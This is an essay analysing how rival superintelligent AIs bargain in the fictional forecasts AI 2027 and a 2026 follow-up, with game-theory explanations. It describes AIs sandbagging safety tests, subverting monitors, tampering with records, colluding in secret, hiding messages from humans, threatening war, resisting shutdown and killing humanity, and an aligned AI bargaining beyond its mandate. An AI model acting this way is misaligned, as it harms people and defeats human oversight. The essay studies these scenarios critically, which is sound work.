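# How rival superintelligent AIs bargain in the takeover and race scenarios of 2025

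## What are these scenarios, and what does a deal between two AIs require?

A narrative forecast predicts the future as a month-by-month story, with particulars such as which company builds what, who steals it and how a committee votes. An ordinary forecast gives a date or a probability. Since 2025 several writers have used the narrative form to explore advanced artificial intelligence. In some of their stories, the most important negotiation is between two rival AI systems, each supposedly working for its own country. The systems reach a deal, and the people they work for do not always find out.

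In a race scenario, companies or states hurry to build stronger AI for fear of falling behind. In a takeover scenario, AI systems end up with control that humans cannot take back. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, describes both a race and a takeover in one of its two endings. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, has since published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a plan for avoiding the worst outcomes.

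### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", which got a surprising amount right, including export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The other authors are Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student interested in AI hardware; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander mostly worked on the prose, and he disclaims any credit for the forecast in *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

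The team started from the present and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the governments and companies and move in turn) and on comments from more than 100 readers.

AI 2027 says that its "race" ending was written first, without steering towards any particular outcome. The "slowdown" ending was added afterwards to provide a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 recommends neither ending, but it treats the race ending as the most plausible. The slowdown ending describes how humans would most likely stay in control after the branch, assuming that they do.

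Every detail in a story like this makes the whole story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the aim is to be as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail. He accepts that vague claims are more often right, but argues that a specific hypothesis is worth working through even when it is improbable. That seems a fair defence. These exact bargains are unlikely, so it is more useful to ask whether the reasoning that produces them holds up.

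*AI 2027* depends more on reasoning in its later parts than in its earlier ones. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast relies on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, extended in roughly straight lines. Its authors are much less sure about what follows. By October 2027 in the story, they warn that they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The AIs start dealing with each other only in 2028. None of the trend lines extends that far, and none of the data behind the early chapters bears on how such systems would bargain.

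### The companies and their AIs

OpenBrain is a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real company is ahead. DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research, and each model helps to build the next. China, short of chips, pools its research under DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By September, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

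That month OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, its performance on some safety tasks improves, as though it had been trying to do them badly. Somebody leaks a memo about the findings. A committee of company and government people then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two versions. In one they vote 6–4 to continue, and in the other they vote 6–4 to slow down.

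Four AI systems matter for the bargaining:

- Agent-4 belongs to OpenBrain and appears in both endings. It is better than any human at AI research, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its goals are a jumble of drives that come to roughly this: keep doing research, keep gaining knowledge and influence, avoid being shut down.
- Agent-5 belongs to OpenBrain and exists only in the race ending. Agent-4 designs it, in secret, around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.
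- Safer-4 belongs to OpenBrain and exists only in the slowdown ending. It descends from Safer-1, a model whose reasoning humans can read, and it serves the committee of officials and executives who oversee it.
- DeepCent-2 is the Chinese system. It is superhuman by 2028, and its developers have failed to give it the goals they intended. Those goals are also somewhat different from Agent-5's.

In both endings, the Chinese AI makes a deal with the American AI. The American AI bargains on behalf of its humans in the slowdown ending but against their interests in the race ending.

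### Why 2027?

The year in the title has caused some confusion. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode) for artificial general intelligence to arrive. Their median, the year by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, was later because the technology could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. Kokotajlo's own median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs doing AI research speed up further AI progress, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the scenario as something like the 80th percentile for speed. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website distinguishing the mode from the median.

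Their forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A larger jump came in November, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

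All the forecasters in that group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They roughly define this as an AI workforce that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

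Others who have looked at the same evidence are less convinced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update goes in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, has a more basic objection, which is that METR measured how far AI is speeding up AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt that second step, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. This looks right to me. The METR result should move someone who doubted that AI research could be automated much more than someone who doubted what would follow.

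For the bargaining, though, the dates matter less than the gap between the rivals, because an AI with no serious competitor has nobody to bargain with. The AI Futures Project put the real gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months in August 2026, close to the six months in the story. But it also acknowledged that China did not seem to have pooled its AI projects, as it does in the story in mid-2026. In the story, the theft of Agent-2 then brings DeepCent to within two months. Without the theft, or something else that narrowed the gap as much, the American system might well face a rival too weak to be worth a deal.

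### The vocabulary of bargaining

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin in law, engineering, persuasion and everything else people do by thinking.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Parents who praise a bedroom for looking tidy may end up with a child who pushes everything under the bed. Agent-4 becomes misaligned in much the same way, because its training rewards answers that look honest, and OpenBrain can tell whether they are honest only on a fairly narrow set of checkable questions.

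A principal is the person, company or government that an AI is supposed to act for. The word comes from ordinary life, where someone who hires a lawyer is the lawyer's principal.

Suppose two sisters inherit a house worth $300,000 and each claims all of it. A lawsuit would cost each sister $30,000, and each has an even chance of winning. If they go to court, each ends up with $120,000 on average, which is half the value of the house minus her legal costs. This is her disagreement point, the amount she expects to get if they make no deal.

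If they settle out of court, they have $300,000 to share, compared with a combined $240,000 if they sue. Assuming they care only about the average result, any split that gives each of them more than $120,000 is better for both than the lawsuit. The set of all such splits is called the bargaining range. Here, it includes every split that gives the elder sister more than $120,000 and less than $180,000.

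Now suppose they agree that the elder will have the house and pay the younger $150,000 over ten years, but no court will enforce the promise. Once the elder has the house, she does better by not paying. The younger expects this, so she sues, even though both would have preferred the settlement. They have a commitment problem, in which a deal that both parties want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

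Verification means checking that the other party is doing what it agreed to do. If the elder sister lets out rooms and owes the younger half the rent, the younger will want to see the bank statements. Seeing them helps only if she can do something about what she finds, such as making her sister resume the payments if they have stopped.

### Four things a deal needs

Two AIs that might fight need four things to make a deal instead: something to gain over fighting, an agreed split, a way to enforce it, and a reason to choose each other as partners. If any of these is missing, the deal fails or one of them makes a deal with someone else.

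The gain from a deal is whatever a fight would waste. The sisters save $60,000 in legal costs. Two superintelligences running rival armies and industries would presumably save much more, and Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as nearly self-evident, saying only that the AIs "didn't want to have to fight each other." The gain is less obvious when one side is much stronger. An AI that expects to win quickly and with few losses gives up very little by fighting, so the weaker side may have almost nothing to offer it.

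Even when a deal would produce a large gain, the two sides still have to agree on how to divide it. The bargaining range rules out the splits that one sister would refuse, but it doesn't pick one from those that remain, and two people can spend an entire $60,000 gain on lawyers while disputing their shares. In the summary of the slowdown ending in AI 2027, the Chinese AI receives "some resources in the depth of space" in return for its cooperation. How much it receives matters a great deal. AI 2027 explains that the Chinese AI is in a weak position because it is less capable and has less computing power, but this doesn't determine the size of its share.

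A deal between the sisters is easier to enforce than one between the AIs, because the sisters live under a legal system stronger than either of them. Two AIs that are no longer controlled by their own governments have no such authority above them. The stakes of a broken promise are also much higher, because the side that gets ahead after signing might be able to take everything. The AIs would need an arrangement under which neither side can profit from cheating later, or at least one under which each could catch the other in time to respond.

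A deal also requires choosing a partner. Suppose two sisters in a legal dispute each hire a lawyer who charges by the hour. The lawyers may find that they have more in common with each other than with their clients, and agree to drag the case out. In the race ending, the two AIs are like the lawyers and the two governments are like the clients. But a lawyer can also do well by serving the client, and Agent-5 could in principle have sought a deal with Washington or Beijing before it sought one with DeepCent-2. The two systems want different things, and Kokotajlo and colleagues grant that for this reason "they aren’t trivially allies". Because both are misaligned, they face a common obstacle in the humans who might shut them down, but that doesn't give either a reason to expect the other to keep its word.

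## What do the AIs agree to in AI 2027?

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments have a chance to make their own deal before their AIs make one, but fail to do so.

### The race ending

By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, the General Secretary, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could topple his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public favours negotiating, but when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, he nods, and the race continues.

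Agent-5 gains the most from that decision. By mid-2028 it controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, it has subverted the system that monitors it, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. It might have managed a coup as early as December 2027. It waits because people could still switch it off, and if a coup failed it could lose everything. Starting to colonise space a few years late would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction.

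Only DeepCent-2 understands what is going on. In early 2028 it is only mildly superhuman, well below Agent-5, but it recognises Agent-5's behaviour because it would do the same if it had the chance. *AI 2027* covers the agreement in half a sentence, saying that the two AIs manage to agree "to support one another's interests against the humans" although their goals differ.

An arms race follows. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can counter them. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Each warning comes true because the other side is acting on a similar one. AI 2027 never says outright that the AIs planned this together, but the arms race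 suits them both. Each country sets up special economic zones where AI does the planning and the usual regulations don't apply, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. Most of the new factory capacity goes into building more factories, which will be useful to the AIs whether or not there is a war.

In 2029, after America and China have both built many new weapons, the AIs help their governments make peace. The governments agree to stop the build-up and to use AI for the benefit of all humanity. They also accept the AIs' suggestion to replace Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is supposed to be the flourishing of America, China and everyone else. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. International monitors watch as America ceremoniously replaces the chips that ran Agent-5, and China follows a similar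 procedure.

The governments install a compromise between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, neither of which shares its government's goals. The governments believe the compromise is between America and China.

The two AIs in AI 2027 make two agreements, about a year apart. In 2028 they form an alliance that rests only on a promise, and for about a year each equips its own country with weapons that could destroy the other's data centres. In 2029 they replace themselves with one system, Consensus-1, which pursues a weighted compromise of their goals. Each AI can at least try to check what goes into Consensus-1, but the alliance has no such safeguard. Consensus-1 can't make the earlier promise credible, because it doesn't exist until 2029. The alliance seems to me the weakest part of the race ending, and it is easy to miss because the later merger gets more attention.

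Consensus-1 has no rival and can improve its odds by gathering more power first, so it waits unusually long by human standards. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and to most people the alignment problem looks solved. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into places where people live. In mid-2030, it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed to almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival.

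The world that follows is Agent-4's idea of utopia. It has laboratories, particle colliders, data centres, and somewhat human-like bioengineered creatures who sit in offices all day approving of the research. Agent-4 benefits because it designed Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. DeepCent-2 presumably gets something too, since Consensus-1 also carries its values. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues confirm that the Chinese side has a place in this utopia and say they skipped the details "because it didn't seem important".

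### The slowdown ending

In this version, OpenBrain gives up its lead by shutting down Agent-4 and spending time on the less capable Safer-1, so by December 2027 the American and Chinese AIs are about equally good. America's advantage is in hardware. The President has shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and had them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has half of the world's AI-relevant computing power, five times as much as its Chinese rival.

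China can see where the race is heading. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The engineers think they could verify an agreement, but neither government quite believes them. Neither wants to look as if it is giving in either, so the talks produce nothing.

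In February 2028, the President asks Safer-3, the predecessor of Safer-4, how to proceed, and it describes three options. America could hold its AIs back and let China overtake it, race hard enough to crush China, or look for a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. The President decides to race. He thinks that if China goes to war, he can probably still make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

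The two countries hold another summit in June. Some of the American delegates wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. In practice, the AIs steer the talks. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. The Americans tell the Chinese delegates this and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights, but the Chinese leaders suspect a trick. The Americans then supply tests for China to run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the conversation gets no further.

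A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer without its government's knowledge. It admits to being completely misaligned, but in a form it could easily deny if Beijing found out. *AI 2027* suggests that it might do this by planting euphemisms and coded hints in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand but people would not.

According to AI 2027, DeepCent-2 wants power, computing resources and certain types of information, similar to the information that helped it solve tasks in training. Ideally it would pursue interesting research forever, gradually colonising the stars for material. These aims have nothing to do with China. The Chinese population is in the way, and DeepCent-2 would willingly betray them, so it asks what Safer-4 will offer in return.

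Safer-4 replies that its own training worked, so it does serve the Americans. It says it will one day help them fill the universe with utopian colonies for themselves and their allies, though they are not yet ambitious enough to want this. Safer-4 is therefore bargaining for something the Americans haven't asked for, on the assumption that they will want it later. A lawyer who did this would be overstepping, but if Safer-4 bargained only for what the Americans had requested, it might give up most of the universe before they thought to ask for it.

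The two AIs settle quickly. Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of the resources in space because it and America are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't care much about Earth, so Safer-4 can do more or less as it likes there. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will go along with it for an additional few percent of the resources.

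The AIs now need the Chinese government to help carry out a deal without knowing about it, so they use a decoy, a public peace treaty that gives both countries practically everything they want. To enforce the treaty, both countries will replace their existing AIs with Consensus-1 and their chips with ones that can run nothing else. In this ending, Consensus-1 is built to put the AIs' secret deal above any later order or attempt at retraining. Consensus-1 and the new chips therefore enforce both agreements, and Chinese inspectors who check that the chips are in place are also helping to secure a deal in which their own AI betrayed them.

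Chip factories start converting in August. The two countries upgrade their data centres in step, so neither can gain by backing out halfway. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. The treaty is very popular. The American Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, is five points ahead by September and wins the presidency in November.

The Chinese government finds out in about 2030, when pro-democracy protests break out and its own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. The protests turn into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by elections. The superintelligences on both sides had been planning this for years. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

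### Who learns the truth

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who bargains | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 |
| What they divide | The goals of their joint successor, and so the future of Earth and space | Resources in space, control of Earth and the fate of China's government |
| What enforces the deal | Nothing specified in 2028; Consensus-1 from 2029 | Consensus-1, running on purpose-built chips |
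| Which principals learn the truth | None | The White House |
| Whom the AIs betray | Both governments, and then all of humanity | The Chinese government |

Safer-4 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing only the decoy story. The White House therefore learns in July that China's AI is disloyal, as American diplomats had been trying to warn China in June. It then joins the deception by signing a treaty that depends on China not finding out.

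AI 2027 considers whether American officials could have warned Beijing and proved their case by submitting to an AI lie detector. It concludes that they couldn't have, because China wouldn't trust an American detector and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one. It doesn't discuss whether the White House would have wanted to try. I doubt that it would have tried very hard, because it had been offered most of space and could have had China's government too for a few percent more.

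It would also have to keep the secret for about two years. In November 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee, which has between ten and twenty members, adopts rules that let all members and their staff read the logs of every interaction with the AI models. If the rules cover this negotiation, many people could know that America has an option to overthrow the Chinese government. Earlier in the story, somebody leaks the memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times* within about a month. It is odd that nobody in the story seems to worry about another leak, although one might not have wrecked the deal, since China had already dismissed one true warning as a ruse.

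A more serious difficulty is that the White House can't tell which ending it is in. Only Safer-4 can read the July message, so officials have to take its word for what DeepCent-2 said. They also have to trust its claim to be loyal. AIs wrote most of the safety tests it passed, and OpenBrain's researchers accept that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't be able to tell until it is too late. American officials in the race ending see much the same things: a popular peace treaty, a successor that the two AIs designed together, and an American AI that recommends it. Readers know that Safer-4 is honest because the narrator says so, but the officials don't have that assurance.

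The betrayal of China is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. The AIs bargain over a "U.S. puppet state", but the Chinese people then get democratic elections and, like most people elsewhere, a much better life than they had expected. It is hard to say whether the elections are real, because two superintelligences arranged the coup and America ends up in control. Ordinary Americans celebrate the decoy in 2028, and nothing in the story indicates that anyone tells them about the rest of the deal before they vote.

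In both endings of AI 2027, the AIs keep their word to each other. The American AI is also loyal in both, though to different parties. Safer-4 works for the committee in the slowdown ending, and Agent-5 works for Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain in the race ending.

### What AI 2027 leaves out

AI 2027 is vague about the shares throughout. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 gets "most" of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets "the rest", which could mean 40% or 1%. How much the optional extra matters to DeepCent-2 depends on that starting share. Another three percentage points would make it 30% richer if it starts with 10% of space, but only 7.5% richer if it starts with 40%. Either way, the three points reflect how much Safer-4 might give, since DeepCent-2 gives up nothing that it values.

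A footnote in *AI 2027* says the AIs arrive at the exact allocation through a process more like "a game-theoretic calculation" than a traditional negotiation, but it gives no inputs and no rule for turning them into shares. Gatlen's critique, *AI 2027 Response*, shows what such a calculation might look like. Suppose a fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would destroy both of them half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and DeepCent-2 winning 10%. They could instead hold a lottery in which Agent-5 survives with 80% probability and DeepCent-2 with 20%. This would double each AI's chances and keep the odds between them at four to one. Gatlen offers the lottery as a simpler alternative to building a joint successor, but the same arithmetic could divide space 80–20. *AI 2027* doesn't indicate whether its AIs follow this rule or another one.

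The race ending has larger gaps. It doesn't explain how the AIs first make contact. In the slowdown ending they use coded hints, which would probably work here too, but exchanging hints falls far short of working out an alliance. The race ending also doesn't explain what DeepCent-2 can offer the far more capable Agent-5. Gatlen suggests that DeepCent-2 could get China to bomb American data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down, and puts the chance that it has enough leverage for a deal at about 70%, assuming that negotiating takes no resources. The 70% is an intuitive guess, but threats like these are the right kind of leverage to look for. Gatlen is more troubled by how the weaker AI could tell whether the stronger one was cheating in the design of Consensus-1, which the story also doesn't explain.

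The short summary on the AI 2027 website omits the race deal. It describes a single AI that uses the race with China as an excuse to spread, builds robots and then kills everyone with a bioweapon. The story still makes sense without the deal, which suggests that humanity's fate in the race ending doesn't depend much on it. People would also have died if Agent-5 had beaten DeepCent-2 outright. The deal determines which AI's projects fill the solar system afterwards, and AI 2027 understandably gives that question little attention.

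The vagueness matters more in the slowdown ending, where people are still alive to use what Safer-4 wins for them. It is also unclear what becomes of Safer-4 in that ending. In July 2028, the plan is for hardware that can run only Consensus-1. In August, the factories are making chips for any "treaty-compliant" AI, and in 2029 people are taking advice from a descendant of Safer-4 called Safer-∞. Perhaps Consensus-1 enforces the treaty while other AIs do the everyday work. If so, the slowdown deal is closer to a contract with a shared enforcer than to a merger of the two sides into one system.

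## How do other scenarios of 2025 and 2026 treat rival AIs?

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives 50% of space to the Chinese AI, 25% to an American AI that has escaped from its makers, and 25% to the AI that serves the American government. *AI 2027* never specifies what share each of its two AIs gets. Steven Veld wrote the 2026 scenario as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to choose the story's events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

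Veld kept the 2027 dates in order to change only two big things. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when its makers find out that it is misaligned. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 lets them shut it down, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw. Veld also changed a few smaller assumptions: alignment is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and the AIs are better at manipulating people.

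### The "corporate merger"

In September 2027, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may soon catch it. If it escaped alone, it would have little computing power and no powerful allies, so it looks for a partner. Chinese hackers often try to steal American models, and Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets the next attempt succeed. A full copy of Agent-4 reaches DeepCent, whose own AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned and already runs most of the company. DeepCent more or less hands Deep-1 the stolen copy and tells it to learn what it can.

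Deep-1 doesn't try to exploit Agent-4 without a deal, for reasons Veld gave when replying to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog. It could study Agent-4's weights and copy whatever makes it so capable, but the weights are hard to interpret, and importing large pieces of another AI might change Deep-1's own goals. It could also use copies of Agent-4 as researchers, but they would realise what they were being used for and do the work badly on purpose. Deep-1 doesn't have time for either approach, because America has far more computing power and Deep-1 is nearly certain that the leading American model will outcompete it.

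Agent-4 takes advantage of this. It demands full cooperation at once and refuses to help otherwise. It can hold out because it could also copy itself to computers elsewhere, and if it asked for less, Deep-1 would take the help and give little back. Deep-1 agrees. The two AIs form something like a "corporate merger", and hundreds of thousands of copies of both work throughout DeepCent's research. Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

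"Merger" is a slightly misleading word for this, because Agent-4 and Deep-1 keep their separate goals, like two firms that share a factory, and in December they claim separate shares of space. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single successor, Consensus-1, replaces the rival AIs.

Neither AI trusts the other's intentions. Veld writes in the commentary published by the AI Futures Project that each does best to cooperate while it benefits from doing so, and to turn on the other once it can seize power alone. The partnership lasts because neither can seize power alone. Agent-4 is more capable, but people at DeepCent control the servers and trust their own model more than an American one, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to switch Agent-4 off. Deep-1 can't catch up with the Americans without Agent-4's help.

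One reader objected that Agent-4 would surely take over the merged group, given how much smarter it is and how well it has already deceived people. Veld replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that Agent-4 would still need the people at DeepCent to go along, but he accepted that a slower, phased merger would have been more rational. He had made the merger abrupt partly to keep the story short. He was also unsure of the game theory. If Deep-1's position is stronger than it looks, Agent-4 may not be able to insist on an all-or-nothing deal.

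Mutual dependence is a better basis for an alliance than the bare promise in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but it ought to weaken once either side has what it needs from the other. By late October, Deep-2 has Agent-4's research insights and is nearly as capable. DeepCent, worried about sabotage, freezes every copy of Agent-4 on its servers. This would be the likeliest time for Deep-2 to abandon Agent-4, but in the story they remain allies. They still have a common enemy, and within a couple of weeks Agent-4 has something new to offer, but it is hard to see what Deep-2 gains from the alliance in between.

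### The threat and the settlement

Meanwhile, the White House has ordered Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3's findings that human experts consider the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway and moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

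By then Agent-4 has hidden copies of itself around the world. In November it releases its weights publicly and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States tries to outbid Agent-4 by offering 15% of American AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. America's closest allies sign up quickly, but more than a dozen other countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin to use Agent-4. Over the following weeks Agent-4 gains control of a good deal of military technology, some of which governments hand over willingly. Deep-2 does the same in China, and together the two AIs acquire the means to kill a great many people.

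The two AIs would still probably lose a war. They put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect their position to get worse as Elara-3 improves. In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. America hits back at Iran's drone industry but goes no further, and the two AIs conclude that they probably can't provoke a conflict large enough to give them an opening. So they contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone, since they care little about it, in return for a share of everything else. They will attack if Elara-3 refuses.

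The three AIs agree to give 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 to manage for America and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of the countries hosting Agent-4.

A quarter is a small share for the side that would probably win, and the AI Futures Project's scenario gives two reasons for it. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction that even a successful war would cause, and, like the people it represents, it prefers a smaller share to a risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they think controlling whole galaxies is worth the risk of destruction. In the commentary, Veld describes a more general disadvantage for aligned AIs. A misaligned AI can use any kind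 of harm as leverage and doesn't need anyone's permission.

Another reader pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to reveal their weapons for the threat to be believed, which gives Elara-3 a chance to disarm them. Veld replied, again on the AI Futures Project's blog, that the two AIs plan to strike immediately if there is no deal, so the warning would come too late to help Elara-3 much. They lose a little by giving it, but they would much rather have the deal than a war they will probably lose.

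That works only if Elara-3 can't stall. Its side is getting stronger every week, so it has good reason to keep the others talking by asking for clarifications and raising objections. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would need to set a deadline that Elara-3 believed in. The scenario covers the negotiation in about a sentence, so it is hard to tell how they would do that.

What follows resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A popular arms control treaty hides the agreement about space, and Consensus-1 is to enforce both. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the treaty. The deception goes further than in *AI 2027*, though. A few weeks after Agent-4 threatened to attack humanity, American leaders do not correct the official story that fears about it were overblown.

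Veld also describes the months between signing the treaty and having Consensus-1 ready to enforce it, a period that *AI 2027* passes over quickly. The special chips take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI-relevant computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger model. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips and hope these are less than 5% of the total. AI companies have to ration their products, the economy is in disarray, and some people want to pull out of the treaty, but the AIs all advise their governments to stick to it.

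By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips. Even its designers aren't entirely confident that it will honour their agreement, but it does. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and people settle the quarter of space left to them.

### What Veld and Kokotajlo make of it

Veld was surprised by how closely this resembles the slowdown ending, since the middle of the story is so different. In his commentary for the AI Futures Project, he says he first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty protecting the interests of many nations, but both "ran into various problems". He borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he doesn't know whether he ended up with it again because he lacked imagination or because situations like this push AIs towards such a solution.

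The two failed drafts are a little evidence for the second explanation. They would be stronger evidence if Veld had described the problems, because other people could then try to fix them. Without that description, we know only that Veld found Consensus-1 useful, which is not very surprising given that Veld worked closely with its inventors.

In a note near the end of the story, Veld says it is plausible that the deal holds and also plausible that it collapses, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to take over and a world war follows. He finds it hard to say which is more likely. He wrote the version where it holds "in large part because it is more tractable to model", so the peaceful ending is very weak evidence about whether peace is likely. Anyone who writes these stories month by month will be tempted to make the same choice, because the terms of a treaty are much easier to describe than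 the course of a war between superhuman AIs.

Kokotajlo finds the move from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests America might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. But he takes the story seriously because things like this happen "quite often" in his group's tabletop exercises.

He also says that, before Veld's scenario, he hadn't thought carefully about what two different misaligned AIs would do if one were stolen and given to the other. His remark is only about this situation, but it may help explain why *AI 2027* gives half a sentence to the alliance between two misaligned AIs that its race ending depends on.

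### How much can a tabletop exercise show?

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, a player takes the part of the AIs. Kokotajlo doesn't say how many of these games ended in a treaty or who proposed it, so "quite often" is hard to interpret. Other organisers have documented their exercises more fully. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a single exercise at the research organisation RAND, and the facilitators of the game Intelligence Rising have written up what they learned from 43 games.

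These exercises are most informative when people play people. RAND's participants acted as a committee of America's top national security officials and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis called "Robot Insurgency". Someone who knows how such committees work can probably guess fairly well how a real one would behave. Intelligence Rising is similar. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it typically has four teams, representing governments such as America's and China's and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Because none of these teams plays an AI, the game can show how a race gets out of control but not what the AIs would say to each other afterwards.

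Having someone play the AI helps, but that person is still guessing at the strategy of something much more intelligent. The players bargain in ordinary language and have to finish the same day. Many of them have presumably read *AI 2027*, and a treaty is an obvious way to end a game.

The result also depends heavily on the set-up. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI arranged a pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government had those qualities and the American one didn't. The AIs won that game easily because China had too little to offer an opponent already ahead, though Kokotajlo thought a bolder Chinese team might have done better. If a different government or a bolder team can reverse the outcome, the share of games that end in a treaty depends largely on which games the organisers choose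 to run.

The exercises can turn up moves that a writer working alone would miss. In one game, the American AI bargained with humans, without needing a rival AI to do so. It refused to work on more capable systems until the AI companies put people it trusted in power, although it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

### An AI that gets rid of its rivals first

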